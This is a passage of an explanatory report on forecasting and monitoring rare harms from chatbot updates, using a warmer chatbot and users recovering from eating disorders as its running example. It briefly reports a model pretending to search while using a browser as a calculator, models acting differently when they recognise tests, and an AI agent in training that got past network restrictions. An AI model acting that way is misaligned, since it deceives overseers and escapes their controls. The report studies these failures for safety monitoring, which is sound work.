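Testers first estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. They can sample many answers to the same query or, more cheaply, calculate the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful sentence. They then convert p to a score,

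ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Testers take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line

log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b.

To forecast for more queries, Jones and colleagues insert a larger n, solve for Q(n) and convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. They assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution.

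Under this assumption, −log p for the worst query falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the tenth-worst of the 1,000 dieting questions has a p of 0.1% and the worst has a p of 1%. Then one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%, so −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. The last three rows of the table extrapolate this trend.

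| Queries | −log p | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 26% |

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 230 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

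Most of these probabilities were tiny because the researchers measured the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, they counted any answer that named the key ingredient or technique. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They also tested ordinary use, giving models standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast how likely the worst instructions were to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method.

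None of the forecasts covered more than about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set. They also assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that assumption fails. If the company's staff write the dieting questions, extending the line only forecasts the results of more questions from staff. Once people recovering from an eating disorder start asking their own questions, the forecast could be too low by any amount.

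Even a representative set of 1,000 queries will probably include none from a group that sends one query in 10,000, and the ten highest scores will then all come from other people. The company could refit the line at each stage of the rollout, using the newest queries. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar use, forecasting how much longer a release can continue at low risk.

### Replaying past conversations

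A company that already runs a chatbot has many realistic queries in its logs. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for using them called Deployment Simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model and deletes everything after each one. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a harm classifier labels it. The share of replies labelled harmful is the forecast for the new model.

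Replaying conversations from the old chatbot could let the company test the warmer chatbot on many more conversations. The warmer chatbot's first 10,000 users hold 300 conversations about dieting, so all one million users would hold about 30,000 in the same time. If the company replays those 30,000 and finds no harmful reply, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the rate of harmful replies, compared with 1% from the first stage. But the 0.01% bound applies only to the warmer chatbot's next reply in conversations that users held with the old one.

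The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour, which matches the paper. It also reported that the simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. These percentages come from 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the standard tests seven. The cases were limited to banned content, such as hate or sexual material, whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 27 cases of banned content in three releases, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard tests 16 times.

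Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. In the final analysis, it did so for 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average.

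In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst were off by about ten or more. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies. "Mental health" means reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

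| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, the previous model's rate predicted the actual rate better than the simulation did. The mental health forecast rests on only about six replies, so chance could explain much of its error. Chance cannot explain the error for emotional reliance, where the actual rate was three times the forecast. That category would matter particularly to a company planning to release a warmer chatbot. The same classifier made the forecasts and measured the actual rates, so even an accurate forecast does not show that the classifier's labels were right.

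Despite these errors, the simulation can help find new faults. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking, a fault introduced in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. However, this is only one fault, and a fairly common one. The method also largely avoids the problem of models behaving differently when they recognise a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests.

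OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replayed messages would contain one case on average. If 1% of those messages came from people in recovery, the simulation would include only 2,000 messages from that group, and the corresponding limit for the group would be 1 in 2,000.

Williams and colleagues report only overall rates, with no breakdown by type of user. They removed identifying information and left out people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, which someone might choose for discussing an eating disorder. A company could still calculate separate rates by topic, because the topic is in the conversation. It could also replay more of the conversations that seem risky and reweight the results, as Williams and colleagues propose for rarer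 failures.

Outsiders can use the method without private logs, though less accurately. With 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so it may contain few examples of newer uses of chatbots.

### Earlier turns from another model

A replay uses messages that users wrote to the old chatbot. Suppose the new, warmer chatbot would gradually encourage a lonely user to confide in it, and would give its first harmful reply on the twentieth turn. The replay might include a twentieth message from the same user, but that message would follow 19 cooler replies from the old chatbot and might only ask for a recipe. The new chatbot could answer it well, and the replay would then miss the harm.

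To measure how much the earlier turns mattered for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had it continue conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2 and others that users had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The two rates did not differ by more than a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The larger errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, including the software that ran the model. The team thinks it can fix many of these differences, and says it has already replaced the system it suspects was mainly responsible.

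This is encouraging for releases that resemble the previous model, but it is less informative about a deliberate change of personality. The comparison also used rates for all users, which dilute any effect on a subgroup. If a subgroup with 1% of conversations had an average rate of harm, a tenfold rise in its rate would raise the overall rate by only 9%. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments, but those estimates also covered all users combined.

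### Simulated vulnerable users

A company needs someone to talk to the new chatbot to see what it does over many turns. It would be unethical to ask people in crisis to test a chatbot that might harm them, so researchers use language models to simulate them. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues did this with a system called SIM-VAIL in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026). The name refers to "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that would support most people make a particular person's problem worse.

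The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action or becoming dependent on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The researchers told it to stay in character while trying to make the chatbot fail. The same model rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 for several kinds of risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation as a whole.

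Three psychiatrists wrote the profiles, and 27 doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. The correlation between a doctor's rating and the automated one was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors. None of the doctors reported being a psychiatrist, though 17 did not state a specialty. However, a psychiatrist on the research team scored a third of the conversations and agreed fairly closely with the automated ratings. The doctors found 80% of the simulated users' messages broadly plausible or better. These checks support the ratings and the realism of the messages but do not show that a high score predicts injury.

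Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and lower for a psychologically healthy user with the same six aims. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for the users with psychosis or mania. Some conversations stayed safe, while others deteriorated gradually, went wrong almost immediately, or went wrong and then recovered. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, scores over the next five turns were about 0.4 points lower on average. This suggests that a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones, which replaying single replies cannot show. But some of the rise in scores may reflect the simulated users' persistence, since most real people do not plan each message to make a chatbot fail.

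The chatbots also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, close to 1, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions were usually safer than older ones, though not in the Grok family. The researchers used OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models, so the tests didn't include the memory or extra safety filters that consumer products may have. Each profile had only three conversations with each chatbot, so a clean result for any one pairing is weak evidence that it is safe.

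An audit like this can show that a chatbot can harm a certain type of user, but not how often it does so. The frequency of harm also depends on how many users resemble the profile, how often they have such conversations, and how often a bad reply leads to injury. SIM-VAIL gave every profile equal weight, whatever its share of real users. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because real patients are more varied than 30 profiles. The term is reasonable for the range of possible failures but not for their frequency, because a user trying to cause failures will probably find more than an ordinary patient would.

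None of the five vulnerabilities is an eating disorder, so the company with the warmer chatbot could write its own profiles with clinicians' help and run them against both the old and new chatbots. If the new one praises fasting more often under the same pressure, the company can look for such praise when it monitors real conversations.

### Producing rare failures cheaply

If a model gives a harmful answer to a question once in 100,000 tries, testers need about 100,000 answers to see one example. They can instead alter the model so that it fails often, for instance with a special instruction, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a case. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the answers estimates the original model's failure rate.

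The correction works well only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the warmer chatbot usually does harm by quietly praising a user's self-control, but the altered version bluntly recommends starvation. In a sample of ordinary size, the estimated rate will probably be too low, because the most common form of the failure is missing. Testers may also train their harm classifier to detect the blunt advice instead of the praise.

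In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods reproduce a model's rare failures. They collected 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, which gave them many genuine examples for comparison. The benchmark's 21 tasks cover simple behaviours that software can recognise exactly, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. These behaviours occur at rates between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10.

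No method both used little compute and produced answers close to the genuine ones. Special instructions took little compute, but the answers stopped getting much closer to the genuine ones after about 100,000 uses of the model. Training the model on genuine examples worked better with a large compute budget, and caught up with the methods that needed less compute after about a million uses. But testers first have to find those examples by ordinary sampling, which is the work they were trying to avoid. All the methods did worse on two more serious behaviours, one of which was directly encouraging suicide.

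Better methods may appear, and Xun and colleagues caution that a method that does badly on their tasks may still work for particular behaviours. For now, testers should not assume that the failures they can easily produce are typical of the ones users will encounter. The main tasks also use fixed prompts, so even a perfect method would not show which users will send a dangerous prompt.

### Choosing which groups to watch

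The company can use this evidence to plan its monitoring without counting it as data from the rollout. Suppose replayed conversations and simulated users both suggest that the warmer chatbot gives people in recovery worse advice about fasting. Before anyone receives the update, the company can decide to test that group separately, give it half of the 5% false-alarm probability, and have staff read more of that group's conversations. It can also use the forecast as the starting assumption for partial pooling, provided it publishes the group's actual counts alongside the pooled estimate.

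A forecast can also help the company choose its bet. Suppose the company expects 0.1 background cases in the group during the first stage. With half of the 5%, the e-process has to reach 40 to raise an alarm. A bet on a tripled rate reaches 40 after four cases, and a bet on a tenfold increase reaches it after two. Because the company chooses the bet in advance and the e-process still starts at 1, the false-alarm guarantee holds however wrong the forecast is. A wrong forecast reduces power by leading to a bad bet, but the company can limit the loss by splitting its stake between the two bets.

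If the company started an e-process at 5 instead of 1 because the simulation looked worrying, it would break the false-alarm guarantee. With the usual threshold of 20, the evidence would have to grow only fourfold, and the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 25% instead of 5%. Adding simulated failures to the count of real cases would have a similar effect. If the company thinks the forecast justifies acting on weaker evidence, it can start at 1, lower the threshold to 4 and state that it accepts a false-alarm probability of up to 25%. The alarm would sound at the same moment, but the reported evidence would include only real cases.

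## When to widen access, pause or withdraw

Once the company with the warmer chatbot has chosen which groups to watch, it has to decide what evidence would make it stop the release. If it waits until the first bad cases arrive, the people who built the update will be deciding under pressure, and they can easily explain away two or three cases. Writing the criteria into a release plan before anyone receives the update makes those cases harder to dismiss.

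### Planning the stages

The company first names the harm and the group in its plan. Suppose it is most worried about relapses that need treatment among its 10,000 users recovering from an eating disorder, and that 1% of these users would have such a relapse in any four weeks while using the old chatbot.

The company then sets the smallest harm worth detecting. If the update raised the relapse rate by one percentage point, full release would cause 100 extra relapses, and a rise of a tenth of a point would cause ten. Even ten may be unacceptable, but the company has too few users to test for a rise that small. The table shows the lowest relapse rate that a single one-sided 5% test would detect with 80% power at each stage of Uber's example schedule. It assumes that a control group of equal size keeps the old version.

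| Share of users with the update | Members of the group with the update | Lowest detectable relapse rate | Extra relapses by then at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 8% | 7 |
| 5% | 500 | 3.3% | 11 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2% | 19 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.6% | 28 |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the formula is inaccurate for so few cases. Testing at all four stages would also require stricter thresholds and therefore more members. At the 50% stage the two arms already include everyone, so the company could not reliably detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, which would mean 50 extra relapses after full release. The company should state this limit in its plan in advance.

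Smaller effects also harm more people before a test detects them. Halving the rise in the relapse rate roughly quadruples the number of members the test needs, so about twice as many of them suffer an extra relapse during the test.

Next, the company sets a waiting period. Suppose half of the relapses that the update causes appear within a week of first use, half of the remainder in the second week, and so on. A one-day stage would reveal about 9% of them, and a four-week stage 94%. If reports take another week to arrive, the company should decide five weeks after the last person in the stage receives the update, so four such stages would take 20 weeks.

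A company that releases an update every two weeks cannot wait that long each time. It could use the full schedule for changes most likely to affect vulnerable users, such as a new personality or a longer memory. For other updates, it could widen access sooner but leave a random 10% of users on the old version for five weeks. That would keep a control group for detecting delayed harm, but 90% of users would already have the update when the evidence arrived.

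Finally, the plan states what action will follow each result. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held workshops on monitoring in 2025, participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Rao and colleagues quote one participant who found it unclear what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly. For the warmer chatbot, the rules might be as follows.

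| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One severe case in which the conversation plausibly played a part | Stop enlarging the release, and have two clinicians review the case within a day |
| Two such cases in one group, or an e-process of 40 for that group | Return the group to the old version |
| An e-process of 40 for all users together | Withdraw the update |
| No alarm, but too few people observed for the full five weeks | Extend the stage |
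| No alarm, and enough people observed for the full five weeks | Move to the next stage |

The thresholds of 40 split a 5% false-alarm probability equally between the two tests. "Enough people" means enough to detect the harm the plan specifies for that stage, so the company cannot move on just because a tiny sample raised no alarm.

OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 followed a looser rule. OpenAI (2024) says it released a series of models and evaluated the effects after each one. When it had not observed significant misuse, it felt confident enough to publish the full model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it. A company can't take back published weights, so it needs stronger evidence for that last step than for a stage it can reverse.

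### Harm before the company can act

A rule that needs five recorded cases, as the e-process did at the end of the first stage, cannot be met before five people have come to harm, and under-reporting makes the true number much larger. If the company records one case in ten, it should expect about 50 people to have come to harm by the time it records the fifth, with a one in ten chance that the number is above 78. If the update has tripled the rate of harm, about 17 of the 50 would have come to harm with the old chatbot too.

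More people come to harm while the company responds. Let k be the number of recorded cases needed for an alarm, q the share of cases that the company records, d the delay between the alarm and the withdrawal, and T the time in which exposure doubles. If the number of people harmed grows in proportion to exposure, the expected total at withdrawal is

(k/q) · 2^(d/T).

If a test needs five recorded cases and one case in ten is recorded, about 50 cases will have occurred by the time the test is met. If exposure doubles daily and the company takes two more days to act, the total reaches 200. A test that needed only three recorded cases would reduce the total to 120. Keeping the five-case test but letting exposure double only once a week would reduce it to about 61.

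Widening access more slowly limits how many people receive the update between the alarm and its withdrawal, but does not reduce the 50 people harmed before the alarm. A company that could withdraw an update instantly would do better with the sharper test, which would reduce that number from 50 to 30. Better recording helps in both situations, because a company that records two cases in ten instead of one halves the number harmed before the alarm.

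If a harm takes a week to appear, the delay has to include that week, because some people who have already used the chatbot will come to harm after its withdrawal. A release that starts with 1% of users and doubles daily reaches everyone within a week, possibly before the first case appears.

Much of the delay in stopping a system can come after monitoring has flagged a problem. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI got past network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but it covers research jobs, not the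 public service. OpenAI took about a day to return to the old GPT-4o in 2025, and a faster shutdown system would not reduce the time people spend deciding whether to use it.

### Comparing the responses

Suppose the update raises the relapse rate among people in recovery from 1% to 2%, but lowers the rate of an equally serious harm among the other 990,000 users from 1% to 0.9%. As in the earlier example, half of those in recovery are among the 5% of users who often ask about food. The table compares the results if the company applies each response from the start.

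| Response | Extra relapses among people in recovery | Cases prevented among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| More review only | 100 | 990 |
| A safeguard that prevents 30% of the extra relapses | 70 | 990 |
| A pause for everyone who often asks about food | 50 | 945 |
| A pause for exactly the people in recovery | 0 | 990 |
| Full withdrawal | 0 | 0 |

Review doesn't protect anyone until the company acts on the findings, so it should stop widening access during the review. The company also needs enough reviewers. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of scaling up human monitoring during a rapid rollout as one barrier to monitoring.

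A company can apply a safeguard to a topic without having a list of vulnerable people. For example, it could instruct the chatbot never to praise fasting. But that instruction is another change to the model, so the company would have to test whether it works and whether it makes the chatbot refuse harmless questions about food. Safeguards can also apply to a named group, such as the new protections for teenagers that OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists in October 2026.

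A pause for one group works well only if the company can identify the group's members. If the company paused the update for users who often ask about food, it would withhold it from 50,000 users to protect 5,000 people in recovery. The other 5,000 people in recovery would still have the update. The pause would prevent 50 relapses but lose 45 of the benefits to other people.

Full withdrawal is the only response in the table that prevents all the extra relapses even if the company cannot identify the people at risk. Here its harms would far outweigh its benefits. If the update's only benefit to other users were a more pleasant tone, however, they would lose little if the company withdrew it. Withdrawal also brings back the old version's faults for everyone, and it can hurt a different small group. Rowe and colleagues found a surge in Reddit posts about losing an AI companion when OpenAI retired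 GPT-4o.

### Acting on a few severe cases

Suppose the company receives reports of two people going to hospital after the warmer chatbot praised their fasting, when it expected 0.5 such reports. Chance alone would produce two or more 9% of the time, so a fixed 5% test would not give a signal until the third report. If the company learns of one admission in ten, it should expect about ten more people to go to hospital before the third report arrives.

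The test also leaves out the content of the conversations. Suppose that before the admissions, the company saw a 10% chance that the update triples the admission rate. The two admissions raise that to 27%. If reviewers then judge that such praise is five times as likely to appear in these conversations when the update is to blame as when it isn't, the probability rises to about 65%. The factor of five is only a judgement, and reviewers who know that someone was injured may find fault too readily. The company can reduce this bias by mixing in conversations from similar users who stayed well and not telling the reviewers which are which.

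Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, also recommend responding to the severity of incidents instead of their number, so one grave incident can trigger escalation when many milder ones would not. They judge severity partly by the user's situation, including how well the user understands what an AI system is and how much real-world authority they have. An older person with declining judgement who still controls their savings would therefore count as high-risk. But the paper gives no formula for combining these factors, so two monitors could reach different decisions about the same case.

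The main argument against acting this early is that severe illness is common enough for some users to become ill by coincidence. Suppose a plan covers 20 combinations of harm and group, with 0.1 background cases expected in each during a stage. If the company paused after any severe case, it would pause 86% of the stages in which the chatbot caused no harm. If reviewers could rule out nine in ten of the background cases because the chatbot was clearly not involved, the share would fall to 18%.

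An unnecessary pause also deprives people of benefits. If the warmer chatbot gives better medical advice, pausing it for people in recovery leaves them, and anyone a classifier wrongly identified as being in recovery, with worse advice.

Withdrawing a system may protect few people if its users switch to an equally risky one. In June 2026, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using them. In WPXI's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, the security expert Alex Stamos says he reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that other public models don't also pose. That dispute concerned cyberattacks, but a company that withdraws a chatbot because of harm to users should consider what those users will use instead.

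These objections apply much more strongly to a full withdrawal than to a short pause in widening access. If the number of people with the update doubles daily, a two-day pause can protect three times as many people as already have it. If the cases turn out to be coincidences, everyone still waiting gets the update two days later. One plausible case can justify a pause, but a withdrawal that denies many people a large benefit should require stronger evidence.

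### Who should go first

The first people to use a new model are often chosen for reasons unrelated to measuring harm. WPXI reports that OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners approved by the Trump administration. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's next major model went first to some cybersecurity customers. Other paying customers were to follow, but users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan were to get no access. In both cases OpenAI was trying to limit security risks. Finding no harm among such customers is weak evidence that the model is safe for, say, a lonely teenager on the free plan.

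The warmer chatbot's company could do the opposite and recruit extra people in recovery into the first stage. Suppose the update harms 1% of them, there are no background cases, and the company checks at the end of each stage and stops if it finds even one harmed person. If first-stage users are chosen at random, they include 100 people in recovery, and the stage has a 63% chance of revealing the harm. Including 300 raises that chance to 95%, but it also raises the expected number of people harmed in the first stage from one to three.

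Whether recruitment reduces the total harm depends on the size of the next stage. If the company would otherwise go straight from the first stage to full release, recruiting 300 people cuts the expected number harmed from 37 to about eight. On Uber's example schedule, recruiting them raises the number from 2.6 to 3.2, because the second stage would almost certainly have revealed the harm without them. A company that enlarges its releases gradually therefore has less reason to recruit vulnerable people into the first stage.

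Even when recruitment reduces total harm, it puts more of the early risk on people who are already vulnerable. The company should tell them what it suspects, let them refuse, and give them an easy way to return to the old version. Consent has limits, though, because a person in crisis may not be able to weigh the risk, and those who agree may be further along in their recovery than those who decline.

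Closer supervision can make recruitment safer. If clinicians contacted participants every week and learned of eight in ten harms instead of one in ten, about six people rather than 50 would have come to harm by the fifth recorded case. The clinicians might also prevent some harm, which would make the update look safer than it would be for people without such support.

The company could instead let people in recovery join later, after tests with simulated users and a trial with everyone else. This avoids exposing them to faults that affect all users. However, results from other people cannot show that the update is safe for this group, so the company would still have to admit them in small, supervised stages. Waiting is the better choice for a harm as serious as relapse, unless the update might also help these people substantially. Recruiting informed volunteers early is easier to justify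 when the harm is mild and reversible.

### What institutions published in 2026

*AI 800-4*, a report by Rao and colleagues that NIST published in March 2026, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It catalogues unsolved problems, so it sets no subgroup sample sizes or stopping rules. The problems include the lack of established baselines, the cost of tracking people over long periods, and how little developers know about who uses their systems. One participant said that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors. Another asked how to tell whether an adverse event disproportionately affects certain groups. How often to monitor remains an open question.

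Other fields have more exact rules. Zhao and colleagues describe Uber's stage sizes and continuous tests, although the percentages in their example apply to all users, not to any subgroup. Vaccine monitors calculate the threshold for a signal before surveillance begins. In drug trials like those Simon describes, researchers calculate how many patients with a particular biomarker they need.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to people outside the company. A model must pass a safety review before it advances. The stages differ in where and how people use the model, so a release to 1% of customers and a release to all of them are both in the third stage.

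日本時事新聞's summary says that OpenAI does further safety evaluations before public release and has outsiders test its most capable models. After release, AI agents and staff look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, illicit copying of the model or misbehaviour by the model itself. The summary does not mention searches for harm to vulnerable users, though OpenAI has measured some of that risk separately, including by estimating conversations about suicide. It also gives no subgroup sample size or numerical rule for stopping a public release.

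OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among its sources for assessing risk. OpenAI currently estimates severity and probability only for the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It has paused work when it thought its safeguards were inadequate. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and after the September incident it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Both decisions show that OpenAI is willing to stop, but users cannot tell from them how many injuries would lead it to withdraw a chatbot.

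Williams and Scurrell's October 2026 proposal comes closest to a plan for subgroups. They divide life into six stages, from early childhood to age 65 and over, and recommend comparing each age group with its own baseline. Longer sessions, for example, might be harmless in adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents. Independent evaluators would establish the baselines using simulated users of different ages before monitoring real users.

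Age baselines would help with harms that depend on age, but people recovering from an eating disorder would still be a small minority within each age group. The company would also have to know its users' ages. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that a difference between age groups may reflect the technology each generation grew up with rather than age itself.

They propose measuring an evaluator's coverage as the share of combinations of age group and risk that have an assigned test, a baseline and a threshold for escalation. But they don't specify a minimum sample size or numerical thresholds, so a company could report complete coverage even if it observed only 20 people over 65 or set its thresholds too high for any plausible harm to reach.
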